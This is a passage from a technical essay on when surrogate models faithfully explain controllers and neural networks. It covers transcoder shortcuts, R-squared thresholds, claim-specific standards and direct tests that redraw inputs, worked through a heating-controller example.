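where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is +1. The first layer has two neurons for each pair of inputs. For a and b, one neuron computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and the other does the same with a and b swapped, so exactly one of them returns 1 if a and b differ, and both return 0 if they don't. The other two neurons treat c and d in the same way. The second layer adds up all four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU again, so it returns 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network clearly needs two steps, because the second layer reads only what the first has computed.

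A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer directly. Anyone reading this transcoder would conclude that the inputs determine the final answer in one step and that the second layer does nothing. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can't write to later layers, recovered the second step.

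The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. For each active feature, the penalty depends on the combined length of what the feature writes to all layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2. Four separate features that each write with strength 1 to a single layer have lengths that add up to 4. Once a feature is active in an early layer, it can therefore replicate what later layers do with little increase in the penalty.

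The evidence from real language models is preliminary. The researchers studied how Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, predicts "sell" as the next word in a well-known software licence. Per-layer transcoders suggested that the model combined general features for present-tense verbs with some memorised details. The cross-layer transcoder suggested a pure lookup from the words of the licence. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and these features were also active on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. These results favour the per-layer account, but nobody knows the network's true mechanism, and the per-layer features might misrepresent it in some other way.

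Anthropic's researchers had noticed a milder case themselves. When the model was asked to complete an analogy between capitals and countries, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven steps, all about Copenhagen, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in the first layer. That is a helpful simplification if the intermediate steps in the original network only passed the same information along, and an error if they did anything else.

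### Does the mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

In an online discussion of the Boolean result, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reader suggested testing the network on values other than +1 and −1, where the lookup table would probably fail. On this view, a difference that no input can reveal doesn't matter in practice, and a description with fewer steps is better if it predicts equally well. Olah's worry is partly that a different mechanism may also generalise differently to unfamiliar inputs.

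One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two programs could multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be wrong for the other. The researchers want to be able to check, for example, whether a model that answers a maths problem carries out the intermediate calculations or has memorised the answer.

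Much of the disagreement disappears once predictions include what happens when someone changes the network itself. Disabling the single neuron in the second layer of the Boolean network would leave the network unable to give the answer, but the transcoder's account, in which that layer computes nothing of its own, implies that this would do no harm. People who edit a model or suppress a feature to make it safer rely on these predictions, so they need the right mechanism even if the surrogate's outputs match the network's on every input. Someone who will only ever run the unmodified network doesn't need it in principle. In practice, nobody can test a language model on every possible text, and knowing the mechanism is one of the few grounds for predicting what it will do on untested ones.

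The heating owner's question is easier in this respect. Whether a controller uses the price depends only on how its output responds to the price, not on how the network computes that output. Two controllers with the same output in every state depend on each input in the same way, even if their internal steps have nothing in common. For example, the Boolean network and its transcoder give the same final answer on all 16 inputs, so if all 16 are equally common, each of a, b, c and d has a total-effect index of 2/3 in both. Flipping one variable at a time and observing the output is enough to establish this, but no number of such runs on these 16 inputs would show whether the network computes the answer in one step or two.

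## How much fit is enough: three answers

The owner of the heating controller has a surrogate with an R-squared of 0.84 and wants to know whether that is good enough. Some critics would say that only an R-squared of 1 is enough. Many engineers who analyse simulations use a cut-off of 0.7, which her surrogate exceeds. Others would first ask what she wants to claim.

### Only a perfect fit will do

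Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people shouldn't rely on imperfect surrogates at all. Her argument goes like this:

1. If a surrogate matched a model completely, nobody would need the model, because they could use the surrogate instead.
2. So a surrogate that explains a model people still need must be wrong somewhere.
3. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.
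4. Users can't tell whether the explanation in front of them belongs to that 10%.
5. So they can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the model either.

Rudin wants people to use readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, instead of building better surrogates for opaque ones. According to her, three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team find flaws in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use an opaque model unless they can prove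 that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

This is good advice whenever a readable controller performs as well as an opaque one. On the jointed pole, ORCAID's rules earned 103% of the original controller's reward, so someone could run the rules instead and have no opaque controller to explain. The battery controller is a harder case, because its decision tree earned 29 euros, while the controller earned 568. A better readable controller may exist, and Rudin complains that many researchers never look for one. Until someone finds one, the battery's owner still needs to understand the opaque controller.

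The argument's weakest point is the inference from wrong outputs to untrustworthy explanations. An agreement rate measures how often outputs match, but the owner's claims are about inputs, and a surrogate that is wrong in a tenth of states doesn't make a tenth of those claims false. The heating surrogate's output is at least slightly wrong in almost every state, yet three of the four conclusions she drew from it are true. An imperfect surrogate can even prove a claim, as when 90% agreement was enough to show that a battery controller used the price. Step 4 also fails for anyone who can run the model, since they can check whether the surrogate agrees with it in the current state, but it holds for a defendant with a COMPAS score, who has no access to the model.

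Rudin's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs almost perfectly and still use completely different inputs. Her example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. She replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could predict the scores fairly well even if COMPAS does not use it.

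This is the problem of the two temperature sensors again. It also counts against demanding a perfect fit, because if the two sensors always agreed, a surrogate that used the wrong one would still fit perfectly. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations, and that name is fair for a surrogate nobody has tested further.

### Surrogates as idealised models

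Some philosophers of science reply that false models can still explain. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the original model and matches its outputs imperfectly. He rejects the critics' further premise that such a surrogate probably can't provide a significant degree of understanding.

His first counterexample is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules didn't interact. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it accounts for their interactions, but students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something true about gases. Another example is a model of why vampire bats feed companions that have failed to find food. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is far from true, but these assumptions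 remove complications that would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing.

Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher says they can make a model simple enough to grasp, flag a factor as irrelevant by setting it to an obviously false value such as zero, or remove real influences so that another stands out. He argues that LIME, a popular method for explaining single outputs, does all three. LIME varies the inputs around the case in question, records the model's outputs and fits a linear surrogate to them, giving the most weight to the most similar cases. In one example, an imperfect surrogate was enough to show developers that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

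*SIDEs* (2024) also points out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, but it gives an example of an idealisation that went wrong. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. They later removed this assumption because it put too much of the blame on farms. The assumption was a problem because people wanted to compare roads with farms, and it distorted that comparison. *SIDEs* notes that inaccuracy alone can't have been the problem, since the ideal gas law is inaccurate too.

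Fleisher lets the interests of the people involved determine which factors are relevant. For example, he defends LIME's focus on small changes because learning that a slightly higher income would have been enough helps a loan applicant more than advice that would require a completely different financial history. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know about any use of race, however little it changed the average decision. R-squared can't determine which factors are relevant, because it weights each part of the controller's behaviour by its share of the variance, regardless of anyone's interests.

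A surrogate's errors also differ from the idealisations physicists make. Physicists know that gas molecules interact and when they can safely ignore this. The heating owner chose a linear formula, but she didn't choose to leave out the price. Least squares gave it a coefficient of zero, and she doesn't know that this is an error. On Fleisher's account, a zero flags a factor that makes no relevant difference, but the price does make one. Leaving it out would have been an idealisation if she had measured its effect and decided that it was too small to matter.

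Fleisher acknowledges that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter compared surrogates with scientific models in 2019 and drew the opposite conclusion to his. They took the comparison as a reason to doubt whether most such methods provide understanding, but made an exception for their own, which uses counterfactuals (statements of how the inputs would have to differ for the output to change). Fleisher thinks they underrate idealised models but agrees that their method is promising.

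He also considers the worry that a surrogate might be a just-so story. He answers that scientists are in much the same position, because they know bat evolution or the climate only through models, which they judge by their predictions and explanatory power. He admits that current explanation methods often disagree about which inputs matter, and that some are easy to fool.

The heating owner has an advantage over the biologist because she can change one input and run her controller again, while nobody can rerun the evolution of bats with one factor changed. Fleisher takes explanations to convey causal patterns, in which changing one thing and leaving the rest alone changes something else, so this is the relevant test by his own definition. By that standard, the surrogate that used only sensor B gave a false explanation despite its R-squared of 0.90, because changing sensor B had no effect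 on the controller. The comparison with science gives a good reason not to demand a perfect fit, but it doesn't show which imperfect surrogates are good.

### A fixed cut-off

One simple answer is a cut-off for R-squared. Engineers who want to know which inputs drive a slow simulation often fit a linear model to its outputs and standardise the coefficients, multiplying each by the standard deviation of its input and dividing by that of the output. In the heating example, all the standard deviations are 1, so the coefficients stay at 0.8 and 0.447. A standardised coefficient is a valid measure of sensitivity when R-squared is greater than 0.7, according to *Global sensitivity analysis for urban water quality modelling* (Vanrolleghem, Mannina and colleagues, 2015).

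The origin of this number is unclear. Vanrolleghem and colleagues credit a 2004 work by Saltelli and others. The same four researchers repeat the rule in *Global sensitivity analysis in wastewater treatment modelling* (2018), but credit a 2008 textbook, Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues' *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*. The textbook's section introducing standardised coefficients gives no cut-off. In its example, R-squared is 0.9, and analysts could use the coefficients "at the risk of remaining ignorant of some 10% of the variance".

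The reasoning behind the rule is easier to find. If the output is a weighted sum of independent inputs, the squared standardised coefficients are the inputs' exact shares of the variance, and they add up to 1. For other models they add up to R-squared, which Saltelli and colleagues describe as the fraction of the model that is linear. A model with a high R-squared is therefore nearly linear, so the squared coefficients are approximately the inputs' shares of its variance. This explains why a higher R-squared is safer, but not why the threshold should be 0.7 rather than 0.6 or 0.8.

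The four researchers had already broken the rule without much harm. In *Global sensitivity analysis in wastewater applications*, Cosenza, Mannina and colleagues (2013) studied a simulated treatment plant with 79 uncertain inputs and 21 outputs. They compared regression coefficients with Extended-FAST, a method that varies each input at its own frequency and uses the frequencies in the output to work out each input's share of the variance. The regression's R-squared was only 0.3 to 0.6, but both methods ranked the important inputs similarly. The regression took 800 simulation runs and Extended-FAST took 39,500.

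Cosenza and colleagues still recommend Extended-FAST for reliably estimating shares of the variance and for detecting interactions, which were significant for some outputs. Vanrolleghem and colleagues describe a similar result from Neumann's 2012 study of drinking-water treatment, in which five methods ranked ten inputs in the same order but the regression estimated the first-order indices poorly. In both studies, a poor fit affected the ranking less than the magnitudes. That is encouraging, but two water-treatment models are not much evidence about neural networks.

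The rule can fail in both directions. Suppose a controller adds up five independent inputs, each contributing 0.14 of the output variance, and the product of two others, which contributes 0.30. A linear surrogate has an R-squared of 0.70, which is at the cut-off. The two inputs in the product each have a total effect of 0.30, more than twice that of any other input, but the surrogate gives both a coefficient of zero.

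Suppose that one input contributes 0.55 of the variance through a linear term, and the linear surrogate captures nothing else. Its R-squared of 0.55 fails the rule. But no other input can have a total effect above 0.45, so the surrogate is enough to prove that this input matters most.

The textbook by Saltelli and colleagues gives an example of both problems, using a model that adds up four products, each of a weight and a quantity. All eight inputs vary independently, and the quantities have a mean of zero. A linear regression on 40,000 runs has an R-squared of only about 0.20, yet its squared coefficients match the first-order index of every input almost exactly, and it correctly identifies the fourth quantity as the most important input, with a total effect of 0.72. The fourth weight is the second most important, with a total effect of 0.58, but its coefficient is zero. Rejecting the regression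 under the 0.7 rule would therefore discard a correct finding about the top input, but someone who accepted it might conclude that the weights don't matter.

Interpretable machine learning has no equivalent of the 0.7 rule. Researchers in the field have not settled whether a surrogate should capture 50%, 80% or 99% of the variance before people draw conclusions from it.

No single cut-off can exclude every surrogate that misses an influential input without also rejecting correct findings, because some claims need a much better fit than others. A fixed number does have advantages, since readers can check it at a glance and analysts can't adjust it to suit their results. A stricter number would also give some protection. With a cut-off of 0.95, no input missing from a surrogate could have a total effect above 0.05. But this cut-off would also reject the heating surrogate and every regression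 in the wastewater study, along with their correct findings about the main inputs. Even Mannina and colleagues accept regression coefficients for finding the important inputs but not for showing that the remaining inputs have no influence.

### A standard for each claim

The alternative is to start from the claim the surrogate is meant to support. A given R-squared rules out some errors but not others. Different errors would make different claims false, so a fit that is more than enough for one claim can be useless for another.

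In *A Methodology for Fitting and Validating Metamodels in Simulation*, Kleijnen and Sargent list understanding and prediction as separate goals. They also treat validating a metamodel as a separate task from fitting it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar proposal for explanations of machine-learning models. They accept Rudin's view that many explanations are summary statistics, and ask when such statistics are useful. They compare them to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither shows whether the patient is healthy overall. Likewise, they argue, someone who wants to "debug" an image model should first narrow that goal to a specific question, such as whether the model detects tennis rackets by looking for tennis players.

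The table below lists the requirements for claims about a controller's inputs, based on the limits on a surrogate's errors. The last column applies these requirements to the owner's linear surrogate.

| Claim | Fit that is enough | Other conditions | With the owner's R-squared of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller uses the input | The input's total effect in the surrogate is above 1 − R-squared | A margin for sampling error | Proved for temperature error and cold outside |
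| The input's total effect is below 0.05 | R-squared above 0.95 without the input | The input varies independently of the others; rare states checked separately | Not proved for price or tank level |
| One input has a larger total effect than another | Their shares of the variance in the surrogate's linear terms differ by more than 1 − R-squared | Linear surrogate fitted by least squares; independent inputs | Proved for temperature error over cold, and for cold over price and tank level |
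| Raising the input raises the output on average | Any R-squared, if the coefficient is clearly above zero | Linear surrogate fitted by least squares; independent inputs | Proved for temperature error and cold |
| Raising the input by a given step always raises the output | No R-squared is enough | The surrogate is never off by as much as half the predicted rise | Not proved |
| Two inputs interact | Their interaction's share of the surrogate's variance is above 1 − R-squared | Independent inputs; a surrogate that can represent the interaction | Not proved |
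| The action switches at a certain value | No R-squared or agreement rate is enough | A known limit on the surrogate's error near the switch | Not proved |

In the third row, the shares are fractions of the controller's variance. All the results hold only for the kinds of states on which she measured the fit. Within those states, another surrogate with an equally good score can't overturn them, because they are facts about the controller. A claim that fails to meet a requirement can still be true. For example, the price and tank level do interact, although the owner's surrogate can't show it.

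A surrogate can fit poorly and still prove that the controller uses an input. If the inputs are independent and the surrogate has only one of them, that input's total effect in the surrogate is 1, so any R-squared clearly above zero proves that the controller uses it. But no fit can prove that a controller never uses an input, which is why the second row allows a tolerance of 0.05.

The row on interactions relies on a part of Panin's proof that covers any group of variance components, including the share from a single interaction. If the owner adds the product of price and tank level to her surrogate, R-squared rises to 1 and the interaction's share is 0.16, so she has proved that the interaction exists.

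If the surrogate's error is limited in every state, we can calculate a range that contains the controller's switching point. Suppose a pump starts when the controller's output exceeds 1, the surrogate's output is 0.8 times the temperature error in average weather, and the surrogate is never off by more than 0.1. The pump must be off when the surrogate's output is below 0.9 and on when it is above 1.1. In average weather, the pump therefore starts at a temperature error between 1.125 and 1.375. Halving the surrogate's worst error would halve the width of this range.

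The requirement for comparing two inputs applies only to linear surrogates, but other kinds can also support a ranking. *Surrogate-based global sensitivity analysis with statistical guarantees via floodgate* (2022) gives an interval for an input's sensitivity. As the surrogate improves, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1 − R-squared, much faster than Panin's limit, which shrinks in proportion to the square root of 1 − R-squared.

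One simple interval with this property comes from averaging the input out of the surrogate and measuring the share of the controller's variance that the result leaves unexplained. The input's total effect is at most this share, and at least this share minus 1 − R-squared. In Panin's example, a surrogate with an R-squared of 0.75 ranked two inputs in the wrong order. The intervals are 0.19 to 0.44 for x1 and 0.56 to 0.81 for x2. They don't overlap, so x2 must have the larger total effect.

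### Choosing the standard before seeing the score

People may choose a flexible standard to suit their result. The owner sees an R-squared of 0.84 without the price, decides that a total effect below 0.2 counts as "unused", and concludes that her controller doesn't use the price. If the R-squared had been 0.75, she might have set the threshold at 0.3.

She could also choose whichever measure of importance suits her. The price has a first-order index of 0, a Shapley effect of 0.08 and a total effect of 0.16, so with a threshold of 0.1 it would count as negligible by the first two measures but not by the third. A fixed cut-off has faults, but it doesn't allow her these choices.

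An analyst can fix a claim in advance just as firmly as a cut-off. Saltelli and colleagues advise analysts to decide what they mean by importance before they begin, and they call this choice a setting. In one setting, analysts look for the input whose uncertainty matters most, meaning that learning its true value would reduce the uncertainty in the output most, on average. They need the first-order index for this. To find inputs that can be held constant without changing the output, they need the total effect instead.

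Before fitting anything, the heating owner could write down that she aims to show the price has a total effect below 0.05 over a year of hourly tariffs, with the price varied independently of the other inputs. According to the table, she needs a surrogate that leaves out the price to have an R-squared above 0.95, and she might require a measured value of 0.96 to allow for sampling error. Her surrogate scores 0.84, so the claim fails the test. She can't change the tolerance afterward to make the claim pass, but she can still report the weaker claim that the price's total effect is at most about 0.16.

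She should also write down how many claims she will test and how many surrogates she will try. If each test has a one-in-twenty chance of wrongly passing an input that the controller ignores, testing 21 ignored inputs would produce about one false discovery on average. If she tries many surrogates and keeps the one with the best score, part of that score will be luck, so she should score that surrogate again on new states.

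She can still explore the surrogate, and she may notice something she never thought to ask about, such as a branch for an unusual combination of weather and tank level. She then has good reason to state a new claim with a margin and test it on newly collected states, because the old ones suggested the claim. Writing claims down in advance can't help with questions that nobody thinks to ask, such as what the controller does when the fault alarm goes off.

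## Testing a claim on the controller itself

Before fitting her surrogate, the heating owner wrote down the claim that the price has a total effect below 0.05. The surrogate's R-squared of 0.84 only showed that the effect was at most about 0.16, so it neither proved nor refuted the claim. But she can run the controller as often as she likes. Any dependence she finds in the surrogate, or fails to find, is a hypothesis that a few thousand runs can usually settle.

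### Redrawing one input

The basic test has four steps:

1. Run the controller on a recorded state.
2. Replace the price with one drawn at random from the other records, and leave every other input unchanged.
3. Run the controller again and square the difference between the two outputs.
4. Repeat this for many states, average the squares, and divide by twice the variance of the controller's output.

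The result estimates T, the total-effect index. *sensobol* (2021) credits the formula to Jansen (1999) and presents a software package for sensitivity analysis that uses it by default.

In the heating controller, changing the price changes the output by 0.4 times the tank level times the change in price. If the tank is two standard deviations above average and the new price is 1.5 lower, the output falls by 1.2, a squared change of 1.44. The mean squared change over all states is 0.32, which is the permutation importance of the price. Because the output has a variance of 1, T is half the permutation importance, or 0.16. This equals all the variance the linear surrogate missed.

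With 2,000 states and normally distributed inputs, the estimate would usually be within about 0.02 of 0.16. The owner's claim is therefore false, and she could not have learned this from her surrogate.

If a controller ignores an input, every difference is exactly zero, so the estimate is too, no matter how few states she tries. This is the case for sensor B when the controller reads only temperature sensor A. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends Jansen's formula partly for this reason, and because it never gives a negative index.

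A controller that picks its actions partly at random can give different outputs for the same state. Its owner can compare action probabilities instead, or use the same random numbers in both runs, as *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does with robot controllers.

### Freezing, combining and sweeping inputs

Freezing an input means holding it at one value in every state. If the owner freezes the price at its average, the term 0.4 x3 x4 disappears and the mean squared change is 0.16. If she freezes it one standard deviation above average, the change is 0.32, and at two standard deviations it is 0.80. Redrawing avoids the arbitrary choice of a value, but freezing is better for some practical questions, such as what the controller would do if the price feed got stuck. She shouldn't freeze the tank at its average while she tests the price, because the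 price would then have no effect.

To find out which input the price interacts with, she can repeat the four-run test for interactions in many states, redrawing the two inputs instead of raising them. In each state, she calculates

(both changed) − (only price changed) − (only tank level changed) + (neither changed).

If the two inputs don't interact, the result is zero in every state. Here its mean square is 0.64. For independent inputs, dividing a quarter of this by the output's variance gives the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving both inputs, which is 0.16. The same calculation for price and temperature error gives zero every time.

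*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses a similar design for robots that act on camera images and a written request. It tests two layouts of the same pair of objects, each with two different requests. If the robot reaches for the requested object, its arm should go to the other location when either the layout or the request changes, and to the original location when both change.

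A sweep moves one input through its range in small steps while the others stay fixed. Since the direction of the price's effect depends on the tank level, the owner should sweep from many recorded states and count how often the output rises. It rises in all of them for the temperature error but in only half for the price. The average of the price curves is a flat line, so anyone who looks only at the average, as many people do, will wrongly conclude that the price has no effect, just as they would from the linear surrogate.

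Sweeps also locate switching points. Suppose again that a pump starts when the output exceeds 1, and that all inputs except the temperature error are held at their averages. The pump is off at an error of 1 and on at an error of 2. The owner can locate the switch, which is at 1.25, to within 0.001 in ten runs by testing the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. A coarse sweep beforehand would show whether the pump switches more than once.

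*STACHE* (2025) looks for switching points in all the inputs at once. It finds the smallest change to a given state that makes the controller choose a different action, and the region around that state in which the action stays the same.

### Looking for structure in the residual

The owner can learn something from the residuals without running the controller again, because her records already contain one for every state. Each residual equals 0.4 x3 x4. If she makes the obvious check and regresses them on the price, she will find no relationship, because at any given price the tank is above average as often as below, so the residuals average zero. Even a flexible curve in price alone couldn't explain them, and she might wrongly conclude that the missing 16% has nothing to do with the price.

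A regression on the product of price and tank level explains the residual completely. A decision tree can find the pattern too, but a single split on either price or tank level doesn't reduce the error, so a tree that requires every split to reduce it may stop before making any. Splitting on both variables at their averages gives four leaves that explain 41% of the residual's variance. It is safer to let the tree grow several levels and prune it afterwards.

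A plot of squared residuals against price also shows the connection, without using the tank level. The mean squared residual is zero at an average price and 0.64 when the price is two standard deviations from average. If the inputs are independent and the surrogate leaves out the price, such a pattern can come only from sampling error or from a controller that uses the price.

For a battery controller with 21 inputs, there are 210 products of two different inputs to try. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of looking significant by luck, about ten will. The owner should then test the promising products on the controller.

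The owner can also refit her surrogate without the price. For the linear surrogate, R-squared stays at 0.84 because the price's coefficient was already zero. If the surrogate includes the product of price and tank level, dropping the price lowers R-squared from 1 to 0.84, and the difference equals the price's total effect. A refit is informative only if the original surrogate could represent the controller's dependence on the dropped input.

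*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that measuring importance requires fitting at least one more model, because shuffling an input forces the original model to extrapolate. Refitting without the input avoids that problem, but a correlated input can make up for the missing one, as sensor B did for sensor A.

Comparing different kinds of surrogate can narrow down what a linear surrogate misses. A surrogate that adds up a separate curve for each input can represent nonlinear effects of single inputs, but not interactions between inputs. On the owner's controller, it would have an R-squared of 0.84, the same as the linear surrogate, so the missing 16% must come from interactions. An earlier example had the same linear surrogate and the same R-squared, but its missing 16% came from the square of the temperature error, so using curves would raise R-squared to 1.

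A better score still doesn't guarantee that the surrogate identifies the inputs the controller relies on. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies open language models as surrogates for closed ones, and finds that a surrogate can match a model's predictions or its mechanisms without matching its attributions. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for. For claims about a controller's inputs, that means changing the inputs and observing how the controller responds.

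### Tests on game-playing controllers

People have often explained controllers without running such tests. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined the use of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a game screen that most affect a controller's output. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 papers. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

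Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of two Atari games whose state they could change directly. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the maps highlight gaps in the wall, and a popular explanation is that the controller has learned to aim at these tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel kept its shape, but the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on the direction of the shift.

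In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. The researchers reset the score repeatedly, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down. The controller's total reward changed in every case, but the maps hardly changed. A third claim was that the maps highlight nearby enemies more strongly because the controller has learned to avoid them. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on the highlighting.

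Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploration but not for explanation. The score experiment is the strongest of the three because it measured what happened in the game. The other two measured changes in the maps, so they show that the maps are poor evidence for the claims, but they don't show that the controller ignores tunnels or nearby enemies.

A more recent case, from Pong, resembles the two temperature sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers that estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down. These controllers play worse when the opponent is hidden or moves differently, for example when it stays still whenever the ball is heading toward the controller's side. Yet their importance maps highlight the ball and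 both paddles, which wrongly suggests that they use all the relevant objects.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* for three controllers that play Crafter, an open-world game. A language model drafts an explanation, splits it into claims and tests the doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the controller. To test a claim that the controller makes a stone pickaxe because it plans to gather iron, the language model can remove the iron and check whether the action changes. It then deletes or rewrites the claims that fail, and omits inconclusive ones or marks them as uncertain.

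To score the explanations, Kim and colleagues had a language model use each one to predict the controller's actions in newly edited states. On average, 46% of the predictions were right, compared with 17% for untested explanations and 18% when the language model only reflected on its draft. The comparison is imperfect because each explanation led to its own set of test states, and the versions without tests did not get an equal number of extra runs of the controller.

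Removing the iron might leave the action unchanged in one state but change it in others, so a failed test in a single state doesn't show that the controller never relies on the iron.

### Limits of direct tests

A free redraw can create impossible states, so Borgonovo and colleagues propose a restricted version. They convert each input to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle only the prediction errors, as Fisher and colleagues do, and convert the results back. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, free shuffling produced points far from the data, while the restricted version kept the new points among the original ones.

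For the controller that reads only sensor A, that sensor's total effect is about 0.10 under the restricted redraw and 1 under a free redraw. If the two results differ this much, the owner should report both.

Atrey and colleagues also warn about "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant parts of the system. Moving a game character to test the effect of its position, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy.

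A controller with memory needs tests over whole episodes. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a heating and cooling controller that receives inputs including the current electricity price and short-term forecasts, and infers hidden conditions in the building from past observations. Suppose such a controller responded to the average price over the past 24 hours. If hourly prices were independent, redrawing only the latest one would measure 1/24 of the price's total effect.

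The owner of a controller with memory should replay a whole episode with a different series of prices and matching forecasts, starting from the same internal memory. If she keeps the other recorded inputs unchanged, any difference in the actions is due to the prices. If she lets a simulated house respond to the actions, the room temperature will also change, and the difference will include the controller's reaction to the new temperatures.

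A change in the controller's action doesn't always change the outcome. A higher price might make it delay an hour of heating without leaving the room any colder when people wake up. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test in which researchers remove the inputs that an explanation lists as critical and measure the loss of performance. If the delay didn't affect performance, that test would miss the controller's response to the price.

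In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) study the link between actions and outcomes separately. They randomly disturb a controller's actions while it runs, observe the effect on the total reward and fit a simplified causal model to the results. The heating owner would need this kind of experiment to test a claim about her bills, but not a claim about which inputs the controller uses.

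Someone who has only logs can't intervene, and logs can mislead because the controller creates correlations between the inputs. In an example from *Breaking Habits* (2025), an agent has to fetch a key before it goes to a door. A well-trained agent always has the key by the time it reaches a certain location, so in its logs the location alone predicts success. Placing the agent there without the key would show that the key matters too.

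From logs alone, we can usually claim only that the price helps to predict the action in these records when the other inputs are known, not that the controller uses the price. One exception is when two records differ only in price and have different actions. If the controller has no memory or randomness and the logs include all its inputs, such a pair proves that it uses the price. These pairs are rare when inputs are continuous.

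### What the surrogate is still for

Panin notes that estimating sensitivity indices directly is impractical for slow models. Most controllers are fast enough. Redrawing each of 21 inputs in 2,000 states takes 44,000 runs, including the 2,000 original ones. But the inputs also form 210 pairs and 1,330 groups of three, any of which the owner could test over many ranges. A surrogate helps the owner decide which tests to run first.

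Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tried this combination of suggestions and checks on models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed, and left eight others unchanged. The language model GPT-6 Astra could run the models but not look inside them. It wrote surrogates with a mean R-squared of 0.976 and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts.

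It also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports on the models, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failed reports described real but small effects. However, 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find in the model. The reports therefore still needed checking, even though the surrogates were very faithful. The surrogates also had a median of 128 terms, too many to read at a glance.

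A script that used only direct tests found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for. The language model's instructions named the same three kinds, so the study doesn't show how well the model would do with unexpected flaws, where its suggestions would be most valuable.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers testing transcoders also take features from the surrogate but measure their effects on the original model.

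The surrogate's other use is to describe how the inputs combine. Direct tests give the heating owner four total effects and the share of one interaction, but no formula. After the tests, she can add the missing product to her surrogate:

g = 0.8 x1 + 0.447 x2 + 0.4 x3 x4.

She can read the effect of the price at any tank level from this one line. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used their readable rules to improve the original controllers' performance.

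### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about a controller's inputs only if the report includes the details below. The right-hand column gives the heating owner's entries for her original claim.

| Item | Heating owner's entry |
|---|---|
| Measure of dependence | Total-effect index |
| States | 2,000 held-out states from a year of hourly tariffs, with the price varied independently of the other inputs |
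| Fit | R-squared of 0.84 for a linear surrogate without the price |
| Claim | The price has a total effect below 0.05; written down before fitting |
| Margin | About 0.02 either way for the direct estimate |
| Direct test | Redrew the price once in each state; mean squared change of 0.32, total effect of 0.16; claim refuted |

The researcher should also report how many claims and surrogates she tried, and whether redrawing inputs created states that couldn't occur. If she had only logs, she would have to enter "none" for the direct test and limit her claim to predicting the recorded actions.
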